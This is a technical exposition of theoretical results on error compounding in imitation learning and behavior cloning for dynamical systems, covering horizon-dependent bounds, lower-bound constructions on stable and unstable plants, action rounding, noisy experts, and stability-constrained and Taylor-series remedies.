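When all the candidates are deterministic too, an elementary argument gives the same rate. Suppose a candidate departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of the expert's runs. It agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. Summing over the $|\Pi|$ candidates shows that, with probability $1-\delta$, no candidate with $p$ above $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ agrees with all the demonstrations. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most 1.8 percent of runs, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000. The length of a run doesn't matter because this argument counts runs that contain any error, whereas Ross and Bagnell's adds up errors over steps.

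The bound can still depend on the horizon through the other two quantities, $R$ and $\ln|\Pi|$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound is linear in the horizon. If the policy may also use a different rule at every step, chosen from $K$ rules, then $|\Pi| = K^H$, and its logarithm adds another factor of $H$, which makes the bound quadratic again. Cao and Xie cite a matching lower bound of order $H^2/n$ for problems with a finite table of states. For random experts, they give the rate as $H\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, which falls more slowly as $n$ grows.

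### What counts as a match

Both theorems hold on unstable plants, which seems to contradict the exponential growth derived earlier. Simchowitz and colleagues trace the difference to how the theorems measure error. Let $Q_t(x,u)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ onward if the plant is in state $x$, the next action is $u$, and the imitator drives after that. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, says that

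$$E_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} Q_t\big(x_t,\hat\pi(x_t)\big) - Q_t\big(x_t,\pi^\star(x_t)\big)\right].$$

Each term is zero when the two actions are exactly equal. When they differ, one way to bound the term is by the largest possible cost, at most $H$. Counting disagreements then gives $H^2\varepsilon$ again. Another way is to multiply the size of the disagreement by the slope of $Q_t$, the rate at which the future cost changes with the action. This is the natural choice for forces and steering angles, but the slope depends on the imitator's loop. With a loop factor of 1.5, a change of $\delta$ in one action moves the state by $1.5^{k-1}\delta$ after $k$ steps, so the slope can grow exponentially with the horizon. The discrete bounds can be independent of the plant only because the theorems assume that exact agreement is common.

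With real-valued actions, a learner may never match the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues consider functions from $[0,1]$ to the real numbers that are *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that the output never changes faster than the input. A learner that is given the function's exact value at $n$ random points can reduce its average error to order $1/n$, for instance by connecting neighboring points with straight lines. But for any learning algorithm, there are 1-Lipschitz functions that it has zero probability of matching exactly at a new point.

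The proof draws the function at random, as a sum of more than $n$ cosine waves with rapidly shrinking random weights. The $n$ observations give $n$ linear equations in more than $n$ unknown weights, so some combination of the weights stays undetermined. The function's value at almost any new point can therefore lie anywhere in some range, and any particular guess equals it with probability zero. Extra smoothness shrinks the error, which falls like $n^{-s}$ for functions with $s$ bounded derivatives, but the chance of an exact match is still zero.

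For such an expert $\varepsilon = 1$, and the quadratic bound permits a loss of $H^2$ when the loss cannot exceed $H$ anyway. The log-loss theorem fails as well, since no finite set of candidates contains all these functions, and the distance it controls stays at its maximum when the actions never coincide. (Exact agreement is also a poor guide to safety: the earlier imitator with the right gain and a small bias never matches its expert, yet stays close to it.)

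### Rounding the actions to a grid

Many robot policies built on transformers make actions discrete by dividing the range of each action into bins. The learner then chooses from a finite list and can match the rounded action exactly at most states. However, Simchowitz and colleagues argue that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially, as their lower bounds for continuous actions imply.

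The earlier plant $x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + u_t$, with the expert $u_t = -1.2\,x_t$, shows how. Suppose the recorder rounds each action to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and every demonstration starts within 0.04 of zero. The expert's actions keep the state small, but they never exceed 0.048 in size, so they are all recorded as 0. An imitator that always plays 0 matches the recordings perfectly, but if it starts at 0.04, its state exceeds 1 after eight steps.

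The rounded expert's error is at most 0.05 at every state, on or off the expert's path, so the expert's loop keeps the gap below $0.05/0.7$, or about 0.07. Rounding does little harm here if a policy follows the rounded rule everywhere, but that rule cannot be determined from these recordings.

Cao and Xie analyze when cloning from rounded actions works. They point out that the learner fits data in which the expert's full actions moved the plant, while the deployed policy moves it with rounded ones, and that more data cannot remove this mismatch. Their guarantees require two conditions, the first of which is the probabilistic version of incremental stability described earlier. This condition compares whole actions, so it restricts the plant itself, at least near the expert's runs. The plant in the example fails it however good its expert is, because actions that never differ by more than 0.048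 drive the states more than 1 apart. Cao and Xie warn that without enough open-loop stability the error can grow without limit.

The second condition concerns the policies. In its simplest form, the probability that a policy chooses different actions at two states is at most proportional to the distance between them. An imitator that has drifted slightly off the path will then probably do what it would have done on the path, and the plant has to remove the deviation by itself. For a random expert, with an exponentially stable plant and a set $\Pi$ that contains the rounded expert, the loss is at most a constant times

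$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q,$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the rounding error. The first term is the log-loss rate, and the second does not shrink with more demonstrations. If actions lie between $-1$ and $1$, then $N$ equal bins give $\varepsilon_q = 1/N$. Constants aside, keeping the second term at 1 takes 10,000 bins for 100 steps and 250,000 for 500. That is a lot of bins, but if errors grew by a factor of 1.5 per step, 100 steps would already take about $10^{17}$.

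A deterministic expert almost never satisfies the second condition, since even the slightest change of state usually changes its action with certainty. Cao and Xie therefore ignore action differences below a few times $\varepsilon_q$. Equal bins satisfy this relaxed condition, and the quadratic term disappears if the expert's action changes slowly enough with the state. For a plant with constants $C$ and $\rho$, this means the expert's slope must be somewhat below $(1-\rho)/C$. This limit has the same form as the earlier one on how much error the expert's loop can absorb, with the plant in place of the loop and the expert's whole response in place of the imitator's mistake. It therefore ensures that the expert's feedback cannot destabilize a stable plant.

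The choice of grid also matters. Some systems learn their list of representative actions from data, which keeps the rounding error small on average over the expert's actions but not for every action. Cao and Xie construct an exponentially stable example with a Lipschitz expert in which the average rounding error is of order $\varepsilon_q$, yet the rounded expert loses a fixed amount per step, however small $\varepsilon_q$ is. This happens even without learning error, because the rounded actions lead to states that the expert rarely visited and that therefore contribute little to the average.

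They also propose a way to avoid the smoothness condition and reduce the rounding term to $H\varepsilon_q$. The learner fits a model of the plant along with the policy, runs the policy on the model, and plays the resulting actions on the real plant without observing its state. They prove that, in general, no method that uses only rounded demonstrations and fits each step's rule without data from later steps can improve on this linear rate. But this is open-loop control, and in the cart example the pole would fall. Rounding therefore makes the discrete bounds useful only on plants where small errors would have done little harm anyway.

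### A noisy expert

Imitation can also require exponentially many demonstrations when actions are discrete. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert whose action is replaced, with probability $\eta$ at each step, by a draw from a noise distribution. The drawn action is both carried out and recorded, and the learner must do as well as the expert would without the noise. They prove that learning from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even with three actions, an expert that is deterministic apart from the noise, and a learner who knows $\eta$ and the noise distribution.

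The exponential arises, for example, in a corridor where any wrong action ends the run and the one important choice is at the far end. The clean expert always reaches that choice, but the noisy expert reaches it in only a fraction of about $(1-\eta)^H$ of its runs, and only those runs show what to do there. At $\eta = 0.05$, about one run in 170 reaches the end of a 100-step corridor, and about one in 140 billion reaches the end of a 500-step corridor. If $\eta$ is well below $1/H$, most runs contain no wrong actions and the problem disappears.

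In this setting, the recordings lack information about the states that the clean expert would reach. Small errors do not grow into large ones, and the plant need not amplify anything. A learner that only has to match the noisy expert would keep the log-loss guarantee, with no exponential factor. On an unstable plant, the exponential factor appears only when the imitator controls the plant, and it can appear even if the recordings are flawless and the imitator is trained to match exactly the policy that produced them.

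Sriraman and colleagues show that asking the noisy expert for actions at the learner's own states reduces the requirement to a polynomial in $H$. In the corridor, the learner can walk to the far end and ask there repeatedly until the noise averages out. They tested the idea by training small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step, with a teacher that had a 0.2 probability of error on each symbol. The student learned nothing from cloning the teacher's recorded outputs, while their interactive method reached perfect accuracy. However, the test was harsher than the setting the theory assumes, because the teacher produced only noise after its first error.

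## Proofs that expert demonstrations alone can leave exponential error

Each failure so far involved one particular imitator, such as the one with gain 0, and a better learning algorithm might have returned a different one. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some tasks no algorithm can reliably avoid such failures. For certain unstable plants, this is true however the algorithm uses the demonstrations and whatever kind of policy it returns. They also prove it for certain stable plants, but only for algorithms that return a narrower, though common, kind of policy.

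### The plan of the proofs

Each proof combines a small error that the learner cannot avoid with a set of plants that it cannot tell apart.

The error arises at the first step. The expert's first action depends on the starting state through a function $g$ that the learner does not know. The $n$ demonstrations give the exact value of $g$ at $n$ random points, and the learner has to fill in the rest. If $g$ depends on $k$ variables and has $s$ bounded derivatives, the best error that a learner can guarantee is of order

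$$\varepsilon_n = n^{-s/k}.$$

With $k = 1$ and $s = 2$, a thousand demonstrations reduce the error to about a millionth. This is an easy supervised learning problem, but the error is not zero, and the expert's actions after the first step give no further information about $g$. The imitator therefore starts its second step slightly off the expert's path.

Each plant in the set has its own expert, but all the experts produce the same recordings because they never visit the states at which the plants differ. The plants need different corrections at those states, and the learner cannot determine from the recordings which plant it will control. To show that the learner has a large error on at least one plant, Simchowitz and colleagues draw a plant from the set at random and compute the average error. The learner's policy cannot depend on the draw, because the recordings are the same for every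 plant. If the average is large, some plant in the set must give an error at least that large.

The argument holds however the learner uses its data. Besides behavior cloning, it covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost that the expert seems to minimize, and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded costs, as long as neither gathers new data. It holds even if the learner is given the cost function and the distribution of starting states, and even if the demonstrations are infinitely long. From any state, some action of moderate size can take the plant to any other state in a single step, so weak motors do not explain the error.

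The cap on costs complicates the proofs. An average error of a millionth could mean an error of a millionth in every run, which could grow a millionfold before reaching the cap. It could also mean no error in most runs and, in one run out of a million, an error of 1, which is already at the cap. The proofs therefore use functions $g$ for which every learner makes an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ with some fixed probability.

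### Unstable plants

Let the state have $d$ coordinates. At the first step, the plant moves to

$$x_2 = u_1 - g(z)\,e_1,$$

where $z$ stands for the $k$ coordinates on which $g$ depends, and $e_1$ is the unit vector along the first coordinate. The expert plays $g(z)\,e_1$ and lands exactly on zero. The imitator lands at a distance from zero equal to its error. From then on, the plant and the expert follow

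$$x_{t+1} = r\,O_t x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -r\,O_t x_t \ \text{ (expert)}.$$

Here $r > 1$ is a stretching factor and $O_t$ is a separate rotation for each step $t$, possibly combined with a reflection. Without control, each step makes any deviation from zero $r$ times longer and turns it in a new direction.

The expert cancels this movement completely. If a fault adds an error to its action, the next state equals that error, and the state after that is zero. This loop satisfies the definition of exponential incremental stability with $C = 1$ and $\rho$ arbitrarily close to zero, so no expert could have a more stable loop. But for the same reason, the expert's recordings contain only zeros after the first step, so a learner can't infer anything about the rotations from them.

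The imitator now has a small deviation that the plant is about to stretch and rotate. It can try to cancel the movement, but it has to guess the direction. If the guess is off by an angle $\theta$ (less than a right angle), even an action of the ideal length leaves a deviation of $r\,\|x_t\|\sin\theta$. On a line there are only two directions, and a correct guess cancels the deviation completely. In 100 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.1 in size, so the sine is about 0.995. Even a guess that is off by less than a right angle then removes only half a percent of the deviation. Observing the earlier steps does not help, because each new rotation is independent of everything the imitator has seen.

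The proof can tolerate much better guesses than this. As long as the cosine stays below $1 - 1/r$, the deviation grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt r$. The probability that a guess beats this threshold is at most $e^{-d(1-1/r)^2/2}$ per step, so with enough dimensions the imitator will probably not manage it once in $H$ steps. Setting $r = 4$ gives a growth factor of 2, and the theorem follows. For every learning algorithm, there is a plant in the set for which

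$$E_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; c\,\min\{2^H \varepsilon_n,\ 1\},$$

even though some algorithm achieves an on-expert error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on all of these plants. The constant $c > 0$ depends only on $k$ and $s$. The policy may be random, may change abruptly from one state to the next, may remember the whole run and may consult a clock. Constants aside, an error of a millionth reaches the ceiling after 20 steps. With $k = 1$ and $s = 2$, increasing the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million postpones this to 40 steps.

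### Dimensions and clocks

The theorem applies to horizons of up to $\tfrac12 e^{d/8}$ steps, where $d$ is the number of state variables. A horizon of 500 steps requires 56 state variables and a horizon of 5,000 requires 74, so a moderately large state is enough for very long tasks. The limit is much more restrictive for small systems. It is less than one step for the cart and pole, which has four state variables, so the theorem does not apply there.

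A more detailed version, in which one can choose $r$, raises the limit to $\tfrac12 e^{9d/32}$ at $r = 4$. With 14 variables, enough to describe the positions and velocities of a seven-joint arm, this allows 25 steps, in which an error can grow about 17-million-fold. But the theorem concerns specially built plants with that many variables, and real arms may behave much better.

The plant so far depends on time, since its rotation changes from step to step, but a physical plant usually follows a fixed rule $f$. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore make the rotation depend on the state's position instead of on time. They place about $e^{d/2}$ separate balls in the state space and give each its own rotation. The expert moves the state from the center of one ball to the center of the next. Inside each ball, a deviation from the center behaves as a deviation from zero did before. Smooth functions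 that equal one inside a ball and fall to zero outside it join the pieces, so both the plant and the expert have bounded slopes and curvature.

A high dimension also helps, because the number of separate balls of a given size that fit into a bounded region grows exponentially with $d$. The expert's path never returns to a ball, so learning one rotation doesn't help the imitator later. The argument no longer applies once the deviation is as large as a ball, but by then the imitator has already incurred a cost of fixed size.

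### Three ways out in one dimension

It may seem that an unknown sign would do instead of all these rotations. Let the plant be

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\, r\, x_t + u_t,$$

where $r > 1$ is known, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert knows the sign and plays $-\xi r x_t$, which again sends the state to zero at once and leaves recordings full of zeros. A linear imitator $u_t = k x_t$ has a loop factor of $k + r$ on one plant and $k - r$ on the other, and one of the two is always at least $r$ in magnitude. A smooth policy is almost linear near zero, so it fails as well.

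However, Simchowitz and colleagues describe three other kinds of policy that do succeed. When $r = 2$, a correct guess of the sign sends the state to zero, and a wrong guess multiplies it by 4.

An imitator with a memory can work out the sign by playing some action $u_1$, observing the next state $x_2$ and computing $\xi r = (x_2 - u_1)/x_1$. From then on it can act as the expert does, even if it did not know $r$ beforehand. A clock would also be enough, because the imitator could alternate between $-2x$ and $2x$. A deviation of 0.001 would then grow to at most 0.004 before the correct guess removed it.

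An imitator without a memory or a clock can guess by tossing a coin at every step. After $t$ steps, a deviation of initial size $\varepsilon$ has grown to $4^t\varepsilon$ if every guess was wrong, which has probability $2^{-t}$, and has disappeared otherwise. The average size still doubles at every step, because the few surviving deviations are so large. But costs are capped, and few deviations survive long enough to reach the cap. A deviation of a millionth reaches it only after ten wrong guesses in a row, which happens in about one run in a thousand. In general, the capped average never exceeds $\varepsilon^p$ with $p = \ln 2/\ln(2r)$, which is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for $r = 2$. This is much worse than $\varepsilon$, but it does not depend on the horizon. Simchowitz and his coauthors call the strategy "benevolent gambler's ruin", after the gambler who bets double or nothing until he has lost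 everything.

The remaining strategy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. It divides the line into rings around zero, each reaching 16 times as far out as the one inside it, and applies $2x$ and $-2x$ in alternate rings. The wrong sign quadruples the state's distance from zero. After at most two such steps, the state is in the next ring, where the sign is right. The deviation therefore never exceeds 16 times its initial size. Such a policy has to switch sign infinitely often as $x$ approaches zero, so its curvature is unbounded.

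If the sign changed unpredictably from step to step, memory would be useless, but flipping a coin would still work. The random rotations defeat every strategy because a guess among so many directions is almost never close enough. With only a few dimensions, an imitator might instead assign different candidate corrections to different rings. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore think the theorem probably needs a dimension that grows with the logarithm of the horizon.

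### Two stable plants

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, a talk about these results, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie point out that unstable plants occur in aeronautics but are less common in robotic manipulation. Their results for stable plants are therefore more relevant to robot arms, and also more surprising.

The core is a pair of plants with two state variables, $x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + u_t$, each with its own linear expert $u_t = K_i x_t$. The two-variable plant discussed earlier, whose imitator cancelled a useful coupling, is one half of such a pair. The numbers are simplest when the free parameter is 0.5:

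$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 0.75 \\ -0.75 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} -0.875 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad K_1 = -A_1, \quad K_2 = -A_2.$$

Both plants are stable without control, since the eigenvalues of $A_1$ are both 0.75 and those of $A_2$ are $-0.875$ and 0. Each expert drives the state of its own plant to zero in one step.

Every demonstration starts with the first coordinate at zero. If the second coordinate is $y$, both experts play the action $(-0.75\,y,\ 0)$, and both plants go to zero. The recordings are identical. A linear imitator that fits them must have the matrix

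$$\hat K = \begin{bmatrix} a & -0.75 \\ b & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where the data leave $a$ and $b$ free. Adding this to the plants gives

$$A_1 + \hat K = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 + a & 0 \\ b - 0.75 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 + \hat K = \begin{bmatrix} a - 0.875 & 0 \\ b & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate now evolves independently of the second, and at every step plant 1 multiplies the first coordinate by $1.5 + a$ and plant 2 multiplies it by $a - 0.875$. These two multipliers differ by 2.375 for every $a$, and the range from $-1$ to $1$ is only 2 wide, so at least one of them lies outside that range.

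| Choice of $a$ | Factor on plant 1 | Factor on plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $-1.5$, as expert 1 | 0 | $-2.375$ |
| $-0.3125$, halfway between the experts | 1.1875 | $-1.1875$ |
| 0, no response to the first coordinate | 1.5 | $-0.875$ |
| 0.875, as expert 2 | 2.375 | 0 |

The halfway choice minimizes the worse of the two factors but leaves both plants unstable. A deviation of 0.001 grows past 1 after 41 steps.

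Doing nothing would keep both plants stable, so it would be easy to find one controller that works for either plant if stability were the only goal. (Control theory has a standard measure for that problem, the *gap metric*, which George Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary introduced.) But doing nothing does not copy the expert. A linear policy can match the demonstrations or stabilize both plants, but it cannot do both.

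### Which policies the stable-plant bound covers

The linear pair alone does not prove exponential error, because a learner that starts on the expert's path and copies a linear expert exactly never leaves that path. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add the unknown function $g$. Half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the learner has to estimate $g$ and any error in its estimate shifts the first coordinate. The other half start close to zero, with the first coordinate at zero, and show only how the experts respond to the remaining coordinates.

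An unstable loop can still hold one particular state in place, as a pole that is exactly upright stays up, and a learner's error might land the system in that state. To rule this out, the proof uses two versions of each plant, which shift the state by slightly different amounts in response to the same error. When the same policy drives both versions, the gap between the two runs grows exponentially, so at least one run must leave the expert's path.

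The bound applies to what the paper calls *simple* policies, which depend only on the current state. A simple policy's average action changes with the state at a rate of at most $L$, and this rate changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. Any random noise in the action must have the same distribution at every state. Deterministic smooth policies and policies that add Gaussian noise of fixed size both qualify.

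For every algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a plant and an expert in the set for which

$$E_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; c\,\min\Big\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{M L^2}\Big\}.$$

Again, some algorithm has an on-expert error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on all of them. Both the plant and the expert's closed loop are exponentially incrementally stable, with constants $C$ and $\rho$ that depend on neither the horizon nor the number of demonstrations. A companion theorem shows that errors of this order occur with a fixed probability, so the average is not due to a few disastrous runs.

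The proof uses each condition in the definition. A smooth policy is almost linear near zero. If it matches the expert on a small ball of states with the first coordinate at zero, its slopes in all the other directions must be close to the expert's, and the argument about the matrix $\hat K$ applies. Noise with the same distribution at every state doesn't affect the argument, because it cancels in the difference between two runs that receive the same noise. The definition excludes memory and clocks because either would let the policy change its response during the run.

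The almost-linear description holds only near zero, so the guaranteed error has a ceiling of $1/(ML^2)$. If $L$ and $M$ are both 10, the ceiling is a thousandth. Ignoring constants, an error of a millionth reaches it after 142 steps, or just under three seconds at fifty actions per second. But the slope and curvature of a large neural network may be far greater than 10, which would make the guaranteed error tiny. Simulation is needed to find out how badly an actual network does on such a plant.

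### Policies whose randomness depends on the state

The strategies that handled the unknown sign also work on the stable construction. The imitator copies the experts wherever they agree, and uses the strategy to choose between their responses to the first coordinate. With the ring policy, or one that cycles through the same three rules, the execution error is of order $\varepsilon_{n/3}$, apart from a term that vanishes exponentially with $n$. This is the error expected from a third as many demonstrations, and it does not grow with the horizon. Predicting three actions at a time has the same effect. Tossing a coin gives a larger error, of order $\varepsilon_{n/3}^{1-q}$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1.

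Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for policies like the coin toss. The average action must still be smooth, but the noise may now vary with the state. They require only that noticeable deviations from the average action are not too rare, which excludes policies that hide abrupt behavior in the average by adding very large, very unlikely actions. All Gaussian policies satisfy this requirement, as do mixtures of a few alternatives with comparable probabilities. For a large enough number of demonstrations, the error is at least a constant times

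$$\min\big\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ \varepsilon_n^{1-q}\big\},$$

where $q > 0$ depends on how rare deviations comparable to the noise's own standard deviation may be. The rarer they may be, the smaller $q$ is.

This is a much weaker result. The proof takes $q$ to be at most 0.01, and at that value the ceiling for an $\varepsilon_n$ of a millionth is only about 15 percent above $\varepsilon_n$. The theorem shows that the execution error shrinks more slowly than the on-expert error as demonstrations accumulate, but not that such policies fail badly. The bound also applies to the root mean square of the cost, which gives more weight to rare large failures than the average does. Simchowitz and his coauthors suspect that the same bound holds for the average. Because the coin toss succeeds, no proof based on this construction could give a fundamentally stronger result.

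### What changes when the plant is stable

| | Unstable plants | Stable plants |
|---|---|---|
| Policies covered | All | Simple ones |
| Error on the worst plant, up to a constant | $\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n,\ 1\}$ | $\min\{1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\}$ |
| State variables | At least $8\ln(2H)$ | $k+2$, so as few as 3 |
| Ways out with the same demonstrations | None | Memory or a clock, state-dependent noise, unlimited curvature |

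The comparison is not quite clean, because the stable construction contains only a handful of candidate plants and a few guesses are often enough to find the right correction. The unstable plant with the unknown sign is just as easy to handle. So the small number of candidates explains part of the difference, and a richer set of stable plants might trap every learner too.

A stable plant does offer a general way to avoid exponential error, though. Suppose the imitator predicts the expert's whole sequence of actions from the starting state alone and plays it open loop. If each predicted action is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the plant's stability keeps the gap between the two runs below $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, since there is no feedback to amplify it. The learner must be able to predict the sequence accurately, but the number of candidate plants does not matter. On an unstable plant,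 the same prediction errors would grow exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues cite these theorems as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure cannot prevent exponential compounding, and use this to motivate their own changes to how the expert collects data and how the imitator executes its actions. They are right about the worst unstable plants, as long as the demonstrations stay the same, but the claim holds for stable plants only if the learner keeps returning simple policies. A different kind of policy trained on the same demonstrations can avoid exponential compounding in stable plants.

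### Limits of the proofs

These results all concern the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues write in the published abstract that "there exist stable dynamics" on which smooth imitators fail, which leaves open how common such dynamics are. The theorems show that for each learner some plant in the set is bad, and which one can depend on the learner. They do not identify one plant that defeats every learner. For example, a learner that always assumes plant 1 does very well on plant 1.

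The demonstrations are also unusually uninformative. In the linear pair, a single noise-free recording of a state with a nonzero first coordinate would be enough to identify the expert that produced it. The same paper proves that ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential error when the expert's states are spread widely enough, even if the plant is unstable.

Every proof depends on the learner not knowing the plant. In the unstable construction, a learner that knew $f$ could work out the expert's policy, because the expert's action exactly cancels the plant's own movement. More generally, a learner that knew $f$, and knew that the expert stabilized it, could restrict its search to policies that stabilize $f$. This would prevent exponential error, although the search might take an impractical amount of computation. From the expert's stability, the learner can infer that the expert's policy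 works on the true plant, but not which plant that is.

The proofs also assume that the learner cannot interact with the plant or the expert after the demonstrations end. A single experiment would distinguish the two linear plants. Starting from $(0.001,\ 0)$ with no control, plant 1 moves to $(0.0015,\ -0.00075)$ and plant 2 to $(-0.000875,\ 0)$. A learner would need more trials for the rotations, about $d$ trial deviations to determine each one. With 56 variables and 500 steps, that is some 28,000 trials, a large number but not exponential in the horizon.

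Querying the expert during the imitator's own runs can also remove the exponential growth. For their plasma, Xia and colleagues prove that the electric field grows at most polynomially if the imitator's error is small along its own runs rather than the expert's. They assume that the field the imitator applies does not vary too sharply in space, and their guarantee holds for a period that lengthens polynomially as the training error shrinks. Training the imitator this way requires the kind of data that DAgger collects.

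## Guarantees from making the imitator's own loop stable

Whenever the gap between imitator and expert has grown exponentially so far, the loop between the imitator and the plant was unstable. If that loop is stable, compounding stops, and the proof is short. Let

$$e_t = \pi^\star(x^\star_t) - \hat\pi(x^\star_t)$$

be the difference between the two policies at the expert's state. Earlier, the imitator's run appeared as the expert's loop with the imitator's mistakes as input. One can just as well write the expert's run as the imitator's loop with an input:

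$$x^\star_{t+1} = f\big(x^\star_t,\ \hat\pi(x^\star_t) + e_t\big).$$

The imitator's own run is the same loop with zero input. If this loop is exponentially incrementally stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, then

$$\|d_{t+1}\| \le \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|e_k\|.$$

The right side now contains only mistakes at the expert's states, which are the ones that training makes small. Summing over all steps counts each $\|e_k\|$ with weights $C, C\rho, C\rho^2$ and so on, which add up to at most $C/(1-\rho)$. If $L$ is the largest slope of the imitator's policy, its action at step $t$ differs from the expert's by at most $\|e_t\| + L\|d_t\|$. The cost changes no faster than the state and the action do, so adding everything up gives

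$$E_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)\; E_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi).$$

Simchowitz and colleagues prove this bound by showing that the slope of the future cost $Q_t$ is at most the same constant. With $C = 2$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 5$, the constant is 140, whether the task lasts 50 steps or 5,000. The expert supplies the run to copy, but the proof does not use the expert's stability. Local stability of the imitator's loop is enough if every $\|e_k\|$ is below the input size up to which the stability bound holds.

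The imitator's loop includes the plant, so a learner needs more information than demonstrations provide to tell whether a candidate policy stabilizes that loop.

### Searching only among stable loops

The most direct method is to impose stability as a constraint. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, assume that the learner knows the plant. It then runs behavior cloning, but only over policies whose loop is as stable as the expert's. They measure this with *incremental gain stability*. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between a run with inputs $u_t$ and a run without inputs, possibly from another starting state. The loop satisfies the definition if, for every horizon $H$,

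$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \min\{\|\Delta_t\|, \|\Delta_t\|^a\} \;\le\; c_1\|\Delta_0\|^{\alpha} + c_2\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\max\{\|u_t\|, \|u_t\|^b\}.$$

The important number is $a \ge 1$. At $a = 1$, with $b = 1$ as well, the total gap is at most proportional to the total input, as under exponential incremental stability. A larger $a$ allows small gaps to close more slowly. Tu and colleagues give an example in which the restoring effect fades near zero:

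$$x_{t+1} = \big(1 - \eta\,s(x_t)\big)\,x_t + \eta\,u_t, \qquad s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+|x|^p}.$$

The factor $s$ is close to one for large states and close to zero for small ones, and the loop has $a = 1+p$. With $p = 1$, $\eta = 0.3$ and no input, the state takes about 35 steps to fall from 0.1 to 0.05, but about 335 to fall from 0.01 to 0.005. With the same $p$ and $\eta$, a constant input of 0.0001 eventually holds the state near 0.01, the square root of the input.

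The number of demonstrations depends on $a$ in the same way. If the policy has $q$ adjustable parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference between the two policies' actions, summed over the imitator's run, then the constrained learner needs on the order of

$$n \approx q\,H^{\,2a-2/a}\,\varepsilon^{-2a}$$

demonstrations. At $a = 1$ this is $q/\varepsilon^2$, with no dependence on the horizon. At $a = 2$ it is $qH^3/\varepsilon^4$, so doubling the horizon takes eight times as many demonstrations. Weak stability is expensive, but the cost stays polynomial. Tu and colleagues also analyze a variant modeled on DAgger. Its bound is worse, and they acknowledge that their analysis does not show the advantage they expected from it.

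To show that the constraint is necessary, they use a plant that doubles the first two state variables at every step. A fraction $1/n$ of runs, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, start with a deviation in the second variable, and the rest start with one in the first. With 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 37 percent chance that none includes a deviation in the second variable. A learner without the constraint may then leave that variable uncorrected, and the average error over 20 steps is about 4,200. The average is this large because the error measure has no upper limit. Only one run in a thousand fails, so if the loss were capped at 1 per step, the average would be at most 0.02. The proofs by Simchowitz and colleagues hold with capped losses, so they are better evidence that unconstrained learning can fail exponentially.

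The constraint is hard to enforce in practice. Enforcing it requires finding a function that measures the distance between two states and shrinks along every pair of runs, and checking it throughout a region rather than only on the recordings. Tu and colleagues call this challenging and leave the constraint out of most of their experiments.

### Matching the expert's slopes

A year later, Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Tu, proposed *TaSIL* (Taylor series imitation learning), which does not need the constraint. It gives the learner the expert's action at each recorded state and the derivatives of the expert's policy there. In the first-order version, the training loss penalizes mismatches in both the actions and the first derivatives.

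This acts on the threshold derived earlier, which required the extra mistake per unit of distance from the path, $\ell$, to be below $(1-\rho)/C$. Let $e$ be the largest mistake on the expert's path and $e'$ the largest mismatch in slope there. If the second derivatives of both policies are at most $M$, a Taylor expansion around the path gives

$$\|m_t\| \le e + e'\,\|d_t\| + M\,\|d_t\|^2.$$

Within a distance $D$ of the path, $\ell$ is therefore at most $e' + MD$. Training reduces $e'$, and $MD$ is small as long as the gap is. If $C = 2$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $M = 1$, $\ell$ must be below 0.05. With $e' = 0.02$ and $e = 0.0002$, the gap never exceeds 0.02, because at that distance the mistakes are at most 0.001 and the expert's loop multiplies them by at most 20. The guarantee covers a tube around the expert's path, and with these constants its radius must be below 0.05 even if the fit is perfect.

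The earlier demonstrations did not include slopes. In the example where every recording was state 0, action 0, one recorded slope of $-1.2$ would have ruled out the imitators with gains $-0.4$ and 0. The two experts in the stable-plant impossibility proof respond to the first coordinate with coefficients of $-1.5$ and $0.875$, so a single slope would be enough to distinguish them. The method therefore does not contradict the proof, whose learners receive only states and actions.

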